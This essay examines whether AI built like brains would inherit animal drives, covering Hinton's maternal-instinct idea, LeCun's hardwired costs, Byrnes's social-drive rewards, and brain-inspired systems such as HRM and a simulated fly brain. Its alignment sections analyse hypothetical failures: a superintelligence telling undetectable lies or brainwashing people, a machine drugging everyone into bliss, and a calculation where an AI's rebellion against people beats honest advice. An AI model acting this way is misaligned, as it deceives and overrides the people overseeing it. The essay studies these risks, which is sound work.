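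In October Hinton spoke at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, describes a choice between an obedient assistant and something like a mother caring for a helpless baby. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), Hinton now questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive an AI's changes to itself, a more cautious answer than he gave the previous December. He doesn't expect the disposition to appear by itself. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes him as saying that "we should be doing intelligent design of these beings", so that they care about people more than about themselves.

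Real maternal behaviour is less reassuring than the analogy suggests. Mothers of many species abandon or kill some of their young when food is short, and a mother rat with pups will attack an intruder. A faithful copy would include both tendencies. Hinton wants only some of this behaviour copied, so someone has to decide which parts to keep and find out how to separate them from the rest.

### Whether care needs a body

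Cognitive scientists have objected to Hinton's call to give AI maternal instincts, as TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reported after he repeated the call at a summit in New York. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that these instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. The trade publication TechCentral.ie agrees, and adds that a machine that only simulates caring may stop doing so when its incentives change.

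According to the website illuminem, oestrogen and progesterone prepare the body for birth and, together with prolactin, oxytocin and the brain circuits they act on, turn an adult that avoids infants into one that can't resist looking after them. But hormones also change what an animal finds rewarding, and software could do that by other means. Keramati and Gutkin's formula, for example, makes water more valuable to a software agent when the agent is dehydrated. An engineer who knew exactly how motherhood changes a rat's reward function could program the same change. Whether the program would feel anything matters less for safety than what it does.

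Thagard's objection is more convincing as a practical one. Nobody has written down everything those hormones and circuits do, so engineers have no specification to work from.

*Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but argues that biochemistry is only part of the difficulty. Simulated emotions are often a means to something else, unlike a mother's care. This is a real danger when developers train a machine to act kindly for some other reward, such as good ratings from users. It is less of a problem for a machine whose reward function directly includes how people are doing, since helping them would then be one of its ends.

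### LeCun's hardwired objectives

Yann LeCun replied to Hinton that designers should hardwire these instincts into AI as objectives and guardrails, an approach he calls objective-driven AI. According to illuminem, his guardrails would include "submission to humans" and "empathy", along with simpler rules such as not running people over. LeCun says these objectives would be the AI equivalent of the drives that evolution built into animals.

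LeCun had described where the objectives would go in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The machine has a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module, which rates each predicted situation s with a single number. LeCun compares this number to discomfort, and the machine looks for actions that keep it low. The number has a fixed part and a learned part:

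C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The intrinsic costs, IC, are hardwired, so training can't change them. LeCun suggests they could make a robot feel good when it stands up, has plenty of energy, meets something new or sees that people nearby are happy, and feel bad when it is in pain or close to a fire. The TC terms belong to a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic costs, much as the rat's value function predicts future water. The weights u and v let another module emphasise different costs for different tasks.

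The intrinsic cost is therefore a reward function that designers choose and the machine can't change by learning. Training can't erode the drives, but they may have been wrong from the start. Suppose the warehouse company sets a cost of 1 for each late parcel and 1,000 for hitting a person. A short cut through a busy doorway would save two parcels from being late, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone. The expected cost of a collision is 1 and the saving is 2, so the robot takes the short cut. A rule against any risk would prevent this, but the robot could then hardly move, so the company still has to decide how much risk to allow.

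Submission and empathy are harder to hardwire than an aversion to fire. A temperature sensor can detect heat, but a machine has to learn what "submission to humans" means. Its understanding may shift as it learns more, which would change the behavior that a hardwired penalty discourages.

The design also has to include curiosity. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the Google executive James Manyika pointed out that planning requires an objective, whereas scientists often just explore. LeCun answered that a machine should estimate how reliable its predictions are and try the actions whose results it is unsure of. He compared this to eight-month-old infants, who throw toy after toy off a highchair and watch them fall. This explains how a machine could find out what it doesn't know, but the machine still needs a reason to prefer an uncertain action to a safe one. In the 2022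 design, the intrinsic cost can provide that reason.

### Reading rewards out of the brain

LeCun would write an AI's objectives by hand. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Mineault and colleagues, has a chapter on inferring the brain's loss functions. Engineers could then reuse the ones that help people and animals behave safely, including homeostatic ones that might keep an agent from going to extremes. The chapter considers inferring loss functions from task-trained networks, recovering rewards from behaviour or dopamine, and cataloguing ancient drives.

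Researchers using task-trained networks train one with a candidate loss function, then show it and an animal the same pictures. If the network's activity predicts the animal's brain activity unusually well, the brain may be optimising something similar. Brain-Score, a public set of tests, ranks models by how well they match recordings from the visual areas of monkeys, among other measures. Visual Brain-Scores stayed flat for six years, while artificial networks became much better at recognising images. Researchers may have been trying the wrong loss functions, or the tests may be unable to identify the right ones. Vision is also one of the easiest areas in which to try this method, because experimenters control exactly what the animal sees. Even a perfect model of the visual cortex wouldn't explain drives such as the one that makes a mother get up when her baby cries.

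Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour. It looks for a reward function that would make what the animal did the best choice available. Many different functions usually fit. If a rat always turns left in the maze, it may want the water, but it may also like the dark corner where the bottle hangs. Even with unlimited observations of the same maze, if a reward function r explains the behaviour, so does

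r′ = r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

where Φ can assign any number to each situation. Over a whole run the added terms cancel out, so they don't change which route is best. Real animals also make mistakes, and an observer can't easily tell a mistake from an unusual preference.

Dopamine recordings might narrow the choice, because many dopamine neurons seem to signal the prediction error δ. Rearranging the formula from the rat's maze gives the reward:

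r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

To use this, researchers also need to know V. A trained monkey's dopamine neurons fire at the light that predicts juice, so anyone who mistook their firing for reward would wrongly conclude that monkeys evolved a drive to see lights. The songbird and fly experiments add a further complication, because different dopamine neurons may carry signals about different rewards.

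Researchers could instead catalogue the ancient drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. For each circuit, an engineer would have to know what activates it, how strongly, and what turns it off. This might take a long time, because the mouse brain atlases contain so many cell types.

A complete catalogue of drives would include some that nobody wants in a machine. Panksepp's seven systems include RAGE as well as CARE, so engineers would need criteria from outside the catalogue to choose which drives to copy.

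Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggest another use for such a catalogue in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017). They propose that human values combine values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. Affective neuroscience, the field that Panksepp founded, could then give AI researchers a starting point for describing what people care about. A machine with that starting point might not have to learn from scratch that people don't want to be separated from their children.

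The proposal is mainly about describing human values, and a machine can use a description of a drive without having the drive. A household robot could know that its owner gets lonely without ever being lonely itself. Using descriptions this way would avoid much of the danger of copying drives, but the robot would still need a reason to act on what it knew.

### The rewards behind kindness

Byrnes has given the most detailed account of which drives could supply that reason. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that a brain-like AGI already exists, that it is as ruthless as he expects such systems to be by default, and that its programmers ask him for a better reward function. He looks to human drives because, if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently similar machines presumably can too. He doesn't want an exact copy, which would include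 unwanted traits such as teenage angst and bloodlust.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes traces much of human kindness to a hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. It responds to how another person seems to be feeling. His description amounts roughly to a product:

reward = f × a × e

Here e is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, and a is the arousal the person provokes, which reflects how important they seem. The factor f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If a close friend (a = 2) seems to be in pain (e = −3), the reward is −6, which is a punishment. The same pain gives −1.5 if the person is a stranger (a = 0.5) and +6 if they are an enemy (a = 2), so the enemy's pain is pleasant.

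Byrnes divides these rewards into four groups, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. "Friend" here includes anyone you admire.

| Reward | What triggers it | Desire it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend seems happy or unhappy | For friends to be happy and not suffer |
| Approval Reward | A friend seems to feel good or bad while thinking about you | For friends to like you, admire you and give you credit for helping |
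| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy seems unhappy | For enemies to suffer |
| Provocation Reward | An enemy seems to feel bad while thinking about you | To pick fights |

The circuit has to respond to thoughts as well as sights. Byrnes gives the example of a circuit that evolution could build to punish you for seeing a big spider. If it responded only to the sight, you would feel better as soon as you closed your eyes. The brain therefore needs one of his Thought Assessors to trigger the innate reaction whenever you believe a spider is near. Thoughts can likewise make you feel sympathy for a friend in another country, or pleasure when you realise that an odd remark an hour ago was a compliment.

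A powerful AI planner with only Sympathy Reward would be dangerous, because it might put everyone on heroin drips to make them happy. Byrnes thinks sympathy pushes people a little in this direction too, for example towards slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. Approval Reward usually stops them, because someone who wants others to think well of them learns to follow norms and respect people's wishes, and eventually takes pride in being someone who does so, even when nobody is watching.

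He would leave out the two hostile rewards by fixing f at a positive value, so that the machine never classed anyone as an enemy. Sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would still be enough for it to stand up to bullies. However, he thinks the machine might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. In his theory, sympathy involves briefly simulating what the other person feels, and a machine with no capacity for spite might simulate a spiteful person badly.

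Byrnes also sees no need to copy love, play or loneliness. He suspects that much of the talk about AI having to love humanity is sentimental, and thinks love relies on much the same engineering principles as sympathy and approval. On this view, the maternal instinct Hinton proposes would have no special safety advantage over other social drives.

### How copied kindness could fail

The notes describe three ways these rewards could go wrong in a powerful machine. The most basic is that the machine cares about the wrong things. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch, which determine what counts as a person. The detectors reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about flies. A machine might treat humans as people treat bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

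Sympathy also gives people a motive to avoid or deny others' suffering. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and people can stop the unpleasantness by helping or by looking away. *Social drives 1* lists other ways to stop it, such as deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, isn't really like a person, or is actually doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering than that they often don't. Part of his explanation is again Approval Reward, because people enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate. A machine that had sympathy but took no pride in being compassionate might avoid observing suffering instead of relieving it.

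Good conduct may also depend on a balance of power. Byrnes debates this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever catch, so nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

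The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the standards of figures nobody could brainwash, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. Byrnes also notices that he worries about lies the other person wouldn't mind, yet is hardly bothered by annoying people in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that his real fear is of failing to be honest, and that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes mostly from the introspection of one man who describes himself as unusually scrupulous, and because no human has ever had as much power over others as a superintelligence might.

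Byrnes suspects that a machine's pride should grow out of something it already enjoys. His example is Bob, who is proud of knowing about wine. Bob may have taken it up because people he admires are impressed by it, or because he loves drinking wine, came to admire other enthusiasts, and then wanted to be like them. A machine that learned honesty to impress someone would probably learn to seem honest instead, since that is what earns approval. Byrnes would rather give the machine an innate dislike of being confused. He hopes it would then come to admire clear thinking and take pride in telling people the truth. He admits that he doesn't fully understand the mechanism and that nobody designing a machine from scratch would think of anything so convoluted.

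The third danger is that desires about outcomes displace pride in one's virtues. A machine that wanted universal bliss and also wanted to follow social norms might slowly change the norms until they permitted the heroin drips. The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue answers that a machine with foresight would notice this drift and object to it. He adds that very strong sympathy would override everything and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. The pessimist accepts this argument but doesn't consider it conclusive.

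A small calculation shows why the pessimist should perhaps have held out. Suppose a machine scores each plan by adding its approval to w times its happiness. Ordinary kindness gets 10 for approval and 8 for happiness, while drugging everyone gets 0 and 100. The machine chooses kindness as long as 10 + 8w is greater than 100w, so w must be below about 0.11. If it invents a better drug that gets 10,000 for happiness, the limit falls to about 0.001. Some values of w are safe in both cases, but the safe range shrinks as the machine finds more extreme options, so a value that worked in testing could fail later. Pride would have to rule some plans out completely, or grow along with the machine's abilities.

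### Putting social drives into code

In section 5 of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers what programmers would have to build. The machine first needs concepts of human emotions that the reward function can recognise. It might have human-like emotions itself and learn the concepts from its own states, as he thinks people do. Or it could form the concepts on its own by watching many videos, after which programmers would search its network for them and label them. He leans towards the second method. He rejects writing the concepts by hand, because a concept such as sadness consists mostly of connections to faces, voices and situations, which the machine has to learn.

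The labels create a problem that also affects LeCun's fixed costs. If programmers keep updating the machine's reactions from new labelled examples, it will eventually meet situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the machine's understanding will change until the old reactions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable but thinks one is unavoidable. He tentatively prefers to keep updating, as people do.

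The machine must also use these concepts when it deals with people. Byrnes would reward the machine for paying attention to people, and use ordinary machine learning to detect faces and speech. He would tune the detectors to humans and not to animals, arguing that people who care about animals will ask the machine to treat animals well.

Finally, something has to trigger the rewards. Videos could train Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in a video aren't thinking about the machine. Approval Reward would require the machine to talk to real people who judged its work. Programmers could choose whose approval counted by having software recognise those people.

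This would be much easier with a detailed model of human emotions and moods. Byrnes says no such model exists and that he doesn't know how to get one soon. His favourite plan is to build a machine that likes working out the truth and telling people about it, and to ask it how to protect the world from dangerous AI. He writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

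A commenter on the notes proposed making the machine averse to risk instead of giving it human drives. Such a machine would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on seizing power, just as a rat that has drunk enough won't cross a dangerous field for more water. Byrnes answered with an example in which people need advice on stopping someone else's rogue superintelligence. The machine can rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of success, or give honest advice that people may ignore. If it loses everything when either option fails, and gains more from successful rebellion than from successful advice, it should rebel unless the advice has a better than even chance of working, however averse to risk it is. The example depends on rebellion having such a high chance of success, so anyone who thinks people could prevent that has less reason to worry.

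Hinton, LeCun, Mineault and colleagues, and Byrnes disagree about which drives to copy and how to find them. But none of them expects a brain-like architecture to produce kindness by itself. They think someone has to identify the desirable drives and install them, which is difficult mostly because so little is known about what those drives are. This counts against the idea that a company could accidentally give an AI an animal's social motives by copying the cortex. Copying drives deliberately carries more risk of unwanted inheritance than copying the cortex does. If Byrnes is right that the same circuit produces both compassion and spite, engineers who copied it faithfully to make a machine kind would also give the machine a reason to enjoy its enemies' pain, unless they knew which setting to change.

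## What existing brain-inspired systems took over from biology

Engineers have borrowed from nervous systems for decades, so we can compare these arguments with existing systems. The useful facts about each system are what its makers copied, what benefit they measured, and where its objective came from.

| System | What its makers copied | Benefit they measured | Where the objective came from |
|---|---|---|---|
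| Convolutional networks | Layers of local feature detectors, as in the visual cortex | Far fewer errors in recognising images | Labels supplied by people |
| Temporal-difference learning | Learning from changes in prediction, as in animal conditioning | Expert-level backgammon | Winning or losing the game |
| Experience replay | Learning again from stored experience, as the hippocampus seems to do | Much higher scores in Atari games | The game's score |
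| Neuromorphic chips | Signals sent only when something changes, and memory beside the processor | Lower energy use | Whatever a conventional network would use |
| Worm-inspired controllers | The wiring of small circuits in *C. elegans* | Good control with very few neurons | Human driving, or a reward for the task |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | A fast and a slow module | Puzzle solving from few examples | Correct answers |
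| "Motivated" training | A larger network that switches on when learning goes well | Slightly better image recognition | Labels supplied by people |
| Whole-brain fly simulation | The wiring of an entire fly brain | Correct predictions about feeding and grooming | None, because the model doesn't learn |

Every system that learns got its objective from people or from the rules of a game, as Byrnes's idea of a reward-function slot would suggest. This is weaker evidence against inherited drives than it seems, because few of these researchers looked for any. An image classifier also takes no actions, so it could hardly show a drive to seek food or company. We can learn more from these systems about inductive biases, the design features that make a system learn some things more easily than others.

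### Vision, dopamine and replay

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that the visual cortex processes images in stages. Some cells respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field, and later cells combine their signals. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) credit this work with later inspiring convolutional networks. These networks do something similar by sliding a small filter across the whole image. A 3 by 3 pixel filter has nine weights per colour channel, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 224 by 224 image would need 50,176 per channel.

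In 2012 a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Faster processors and more data contributed to this result, along with the structure borrowed from biology. That structure builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an edge looks the same anywhere in a picture, but it includes no assumption about what is worth seeking. Later networks called vision transformers have much less of this structure and still match convolutional networks when they train on enough images, so the structure helps most when examples are scarce.

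Temporal-difference learning, which has a closer connection with motivation, was developed by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in the 1980s, partly from psychologists' models of how animals learn to expect food. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon then used it to reach expert level at backgammon by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its only reward. Neuroscientists noticed only in the 1990s that dopamine neurons behave as the algorithm predicts. Later, AI researchers found that programs learn better if they predict a range of possible rewards instead of an average, and in 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported signs of the same scheme in the dopamine neurons of mice. A resemblance between a program and a brain's reward system therefore doesn't show that anyone copied the brain or its rewards.

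Experience replay has a similar history. Long-Ji Lin proposed it for robots in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a sleeping rat's hippocampus repeat patterns from its earlier explorations. DeepMind's Atari program stored its recent experiences and learned from random samples of them. Removing the store cut the program's score at the game Breakout from about 317 to 10.

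Reward also affects replay in rats, whose hippocampus replays a route in reverse more often after the reward at its end has increased. The Atari program sampled its memories evenly, but a later version favoured memories with large prediction errors and did better in 41 of 49 games. This gives the later version something of a motivational dynamic, because outcomes that were better or worse than expected affect what it learns next. The reward used to calculate those errors was still the game's score.

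### Energy-saving chips and circuits from a worm

Most neurons communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, and stay mostly silent when they have no signal to pass on. Spiking networks copy this. Each unit adds up its inputs and sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. Neuromorphic chips are designed to handle these pulses and keep memory next to the circuits that compute, so they use less energy moving data. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Intel's research chip Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it produced text up to three times as fast as transformer language models on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. The researchers had to redesign the model to suit the chip, so the saving doesn't come from the hardware alone.

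Halving power use is useful, but the reduction is tiny compared with the gap between a brain and a data centre. Efficiency and motivation are easy to confuse because they evolved together in animals. Brains use little power because animals that needed less food survived more often, and those same animals evolved hunger. Copying the brain's efficiency in a chip doesn't give the chip a drive to seek electricity. The network running on it learns to predict text, as it would on any other hardware.

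Circuits from the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, are a better test because some of them produce specific behaviour. In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues built a controller with 19 neurons and 253 connections that keeps a car in its lane. They borrowed the worm's general layout, in which signals pass from sensory neurons through two intermediate layers to motor neurons. A conventional convolutional network first processed the camera images. The controller learned by imitating human steering, so its objective came from the drivers.

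In *A Natural Lottery Ticket Winner* (2020), Hasani and colleagues took the circuit that makes the worm *C. elegans* back away when someone taps its dish, kept the wiring, and searched for new connection strengths that suited other tasks. The circuit learned to park a small robot, among other things, and performed about as well as conventional networks or better. This suggests that keeping a circuit's wiring does not necessarily preserve the behaviour it evolved for, although the researchers did not test whether any of the old reflex remained.

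AI systems can inherit behaviour when engineers copy more of an animal's wiring. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control*, Nikhil Bhattasali, Anthony Zador and Tatiana Engel (2022) based a controller for a simulated swimmer on the worm's circuits for movement. They preserved which connections excite and which inhibit, and chose the initial strengths to match. The swimmer moved fairly well before any training, then learned from much less data than a standard network with many more parameters. By removing parts of the design, the researchers found that the fixed pattern of excitation and inhibition was crucial for learning, while the initial strengths contributed to the good start. The swimmer thus inherited a way of moving, but its reason to move was a reward for speed that the researchers had chosen.

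### Does the biological part do the work?

These older systems mix biology with so much engineering that it is hard to tell which part helps. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a clearer test because other researchers analyzed its parts within months. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a design based on three features of the brain: higher areas of the cortex form more abstract representations than lower areas, higher areas work more slowly, and feedback between areas refines the result.

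HRM has a fast module for details and a slow module for planning. Each has an internal state, a list of numbers that it keeps revising. If x is the puzzle, the states change as follows:

fast ← F(fast, slow, x), at every step

slow ← S(slow, fast), once every T steps

After several rounds, HRM computes its answer from the slow state. It can then feed both states back in and repeat the procedure, up to 16 times. The researchers tested it on mazes, hard Sudokus and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a transformation from two or three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. HRM has 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples. It solved 40.3 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high.

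The training signal has two parts. One penalises every wrong square in the answer. The other is a reward that teaches HRM when to stop. It is 1 for stopping with a correct answer and 0 for stopping with a wrong one or continuing. If HRM estimates a 60 per cent chance that its present answer is right and a 70 per cent chance after another round, it should continue. The reward does not fall with the time or electricity used. An animal that deliberates gets hungrier and may miss its chance, but HRM faces nothing similar, only an upper limit on the number of rounds. Its makers describe the stopping rule as inspired by the way the brain adjusts its effort to a task's difficulty and rewards, but they rewarded only correct answers.

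Wang and colleagues also compared HRM's activity with that of the mouse cortex. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity makes use of:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. The ratio is 2 when there are two equal directions and near 1 when one direction accounts for almost all the variation. After training on Sudokus, HRM's slow module scored 89.95, about three times the fast module's 30.22. In the mouse cortex, higher areas score about 2.25 times as high as lower areas. The two modules had scored almost the same before training, so the resemblance arose while HRM learned Sudoku. Wang and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, but it does show that a machine's activity can become more like a cortex's while the machine learns only to solve Sudokus.

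In August 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published its own tests of HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 per cent on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps hidden from developers, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then replaced the fast and slow modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, changing nothing else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of its small lead.

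Repeating the whole procedure mattered much more. A single repetition raised the score by 13 points, and running eight rounds instead of one doubled it. Most of this benefit came from repetition during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both used only one round to answer.

ARC Prize also found that HRM relied heavily on training on example pairs from the same puzzles it would be tested on. Each puzzle has an identifier, and HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier wasn't in its training data. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) counts about 449 million further parameters in the table that stores these identifiers, so the figure of 27 million covers only the network.

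Biology may have contributed something to HRM, since feedback was one of the three features that inspired it and the repeated rounds are a form of feedback. But computer scientists had already put a similar loop around a transformer in the Universal Transformer. The loop works without the two modules and can be justified without neuroscience.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, tested this by dropping the biological argument. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small network for both jobs. She reinterprets the slow state as the current draft of the answer and the fast state as the reasoning behind it. TRM has 7 million parameters and scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The paper won first prize for papers in that year's competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). TRM solved 87.4 per cent of hard Sudokus, compared with HRM's 55.0 per cent. When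 it was given two separate networks, as in HRM, it solved 82.4 per cent.

Her largest gain came from removing a restriction on how the network learns from its mistakes. Training involves calculating how each earlier step contributed to an error. HRM traces the error only through the last update of each module, which Wang and colleagues defended partly on the grounds that a brain is unlikely to store a full record of its own activity. TRM traces it through a complete cycle of updates. When TRM used HRM's shortcut instead, it solved only 56.5 per cent of the Sudokus.

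One of the three features has since made a partial return. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged TRM's two states into one and gave its channels different speeds. Each channel s keeps a running average of the network's outputs o:

s ← (1 − a)s + a·o

The fastest channels have a = 1 and hold only the latest output. The slowest have a = 1/49 and average over dozens of outputs, and the model takes its answer from the slower half. It solved 91.2 per cent of the hard Sudokus, compared with 81.9 per cent when all channels had the same speed and 55.0 per cent with no averaging. Mixing fast and slow processing therefore helps, and Glass and colleagues think this is because the slow channels stop the network from memorising its training puzzles. Adding more levels looks less promising so far, though the question is still open. Neri and colleagues gave HRM, TRM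 and a related model an extra intermediate state and found no consistent advantage, but they trained with so little computing power that hardly any version solved a puzzle.

A plain design can also reach the same scores. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). All of these models are now far behind the leaders on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder scored 87.22 per cent with a language model that writes and tests programs (*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25 per cent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03 per cent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

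| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, public puzzles | 27 million | 40.3% | 5% | Wang and colleagues; Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| HRM, hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% | ARC Prize |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| TRM with one state | About 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% | Glass and colleagues |
| Small plain transformer | Not given | 44% | 7% | Vakde |
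| Program-writing agents | 176 billion | Not given | 87.22% | Frieder |
| Winner of the 2026 competition | Not given | Not given | 91.25% | Faisal |

The comparison is rough, because the scores come from different sets of puzzles and Frieder's language model is about 6,500 times the size of HRM. HRM's achievement was to do fairly well with little data and a small network, as its successors also do. But a buyer would learn little about such a system from the label "brain-inspired". The brain-like hierarchy could be removed with little loss of performance, and every version, with or without it, was trained on correct answers.

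### An emotion that schedules training

*Motivation Is Something You Need* (Acheli and Gaaloul, February 2026) borrows from Panksepp's list of emotions, whereas HRM borrowed from the cortex. It starts from SEEKING, the system that makes an animal explore and anticipate reward. It cites a brain-imaging study, co-written by Luiz Pessoa, for the idea that motivation recruits wider areas of the brain and improves performance. Acheli and Gaaloul wanted an artificial network to do the same during training.

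Acheli and Gaaloul's method uses a small network inside a larger one. Training starts with the small network. If its error falls for several batches of images in a row, this counts as motivation, and the method copies the small network's weights into the larger one and trains the whole network. As soon as the error stops falling, the method copies the shared weights back and returns to training the small one. Acheli and Gaaloul compare the trigger to a student who grasps the premise of a subject and becomes eager to explore it.

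The benefits on the original tasks were mostly small. A 20-layer network's accuracy on a standard set of small images rose from 92.62 to 92.83 per cent, about as much as the results varied between runs. On the much larger ImageNet, a 50-layer network improved from 78.06 to 78.40 per cent. In one family of networks, the larger network also did better than with ordinary training, although it was active only part of the time. The researchers compare this to dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one.

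The 50-layer network and its ordinary version differed by a third of a point on ImageNet. When retrained to recognise flowers, the network reached 94.67 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.56 per cent for the ordinary version. The size of that gap is surprising, and the result needs replication before anyone builds on it.

Acheli and Gaaloul also tested whether it mattered that the larger network was switched on at "motivated" moments. Switching it on at completely random times reduced the 20-layer network's accuracy to 92.38 per cent. Keeping the usual number of activations in each round of training but choosing the moments at random gave 92.62 per cent, the same as ordinary training. The motivation rule gave the best average accuracy, but the differences are too small to establish that its timing helps.

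This method keeps very little of SEEKING. SEEKING changes what an animal does, but this network receives images in the same way whether or not it is "motivated", and success always means giving the label that people gave. The larger network also switches on only after a run of success, whereas SEEKING keeps an animal searching before it has found anything. The method does loosely copy one motivational dynamic, in which an internal signal determines how much capacity goes into the task. But this happens only during training, and the finished network has no motivated state.

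### Copying a whole fly brain

These engineers each copied a principle from the brain and left out the rest. A connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them, lets engineers copy everything on the map instead. If engineers can copy drives without noticing, they should do so with this approach.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly as a spiking network that does not learn, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The researchers gave all neurons the same basic electrical properties, taken from earlier work. They set the only free parameter, the effect of a single synapse,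 based on how strongly sugar activated a motor neuron for feeding.

When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring to the motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Activating water-sensing neurons had a similar effect, while activating bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to sugar. Activating touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae excited a small group of neurons known to make flies groom them. The team also used light to activate neurons in living flies, and the model had correctly predicted many of the ones that triggered feeding movements.

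The simulated fly brain is the clearest case in which a copy inherited something like an animal's preferences. It responds to sugar and bitterness in opposite ways because evolution wired the fly to do so, not because anyone wrote a rule that one is good and the other bad. LeCun and Zador's evolutionary argument doesn't apply to this kind of copy. A robot with this brain and a suitable body would stick out its feeding tube at sugar, regardless of its intended purpose.

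But the simulation has a feeding reflex without hunger. It has nothing like the falling water level that makes drinking rewarding to the thirsty rat. A starved fly extends its proboscis for a weaker sugar solution than a fed one does, because hormones and neuromodulators change how its taste circuits respond. Shiu and colleagues left these signals out, and the wiring map doesn't record their levels. The model therefore responds to the same sugar in the same way however long it has gone without any. Its neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, so it never goes looking for food.

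In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a detailed physical simulation of a fly's body that could walk and fly. They trained conventional neural networks to control it, rewarding them for imitating recordings of real flies. The movements therefore came from biology, but neither the controller nor its objective came from a connectome. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems used the simulated brain to steer a simulated fly body that walked, groomed and fed. The brain map does not include the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move a fly's legs, so Eon's engineers chose which brain signals should trigger which movements, and ready-made controllers carried the movements out. The model contains no measure of how much food the fly needs, although a viewer who watches it walk to its food could easily credit it with an appetite.

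Even a complete wiring map leaves out details that engineers have to supply, and they can choose those details to suit their own objectives. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) copied the wiring of the fly's motion-vision system but didn't know how strong its connections were. They found suitable strengths by training the network to detect movement in videos, and many of its neurons then responded as the corresponding neurons do in living flies. This worked because the circuit plausibly evolved to detect movement. An engineer who used the same method on a feeding circuit would have to decide what the circuit was for, and one working for a warehouse company might train it to find parcels.

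## What happens when hunger-like drives are built in

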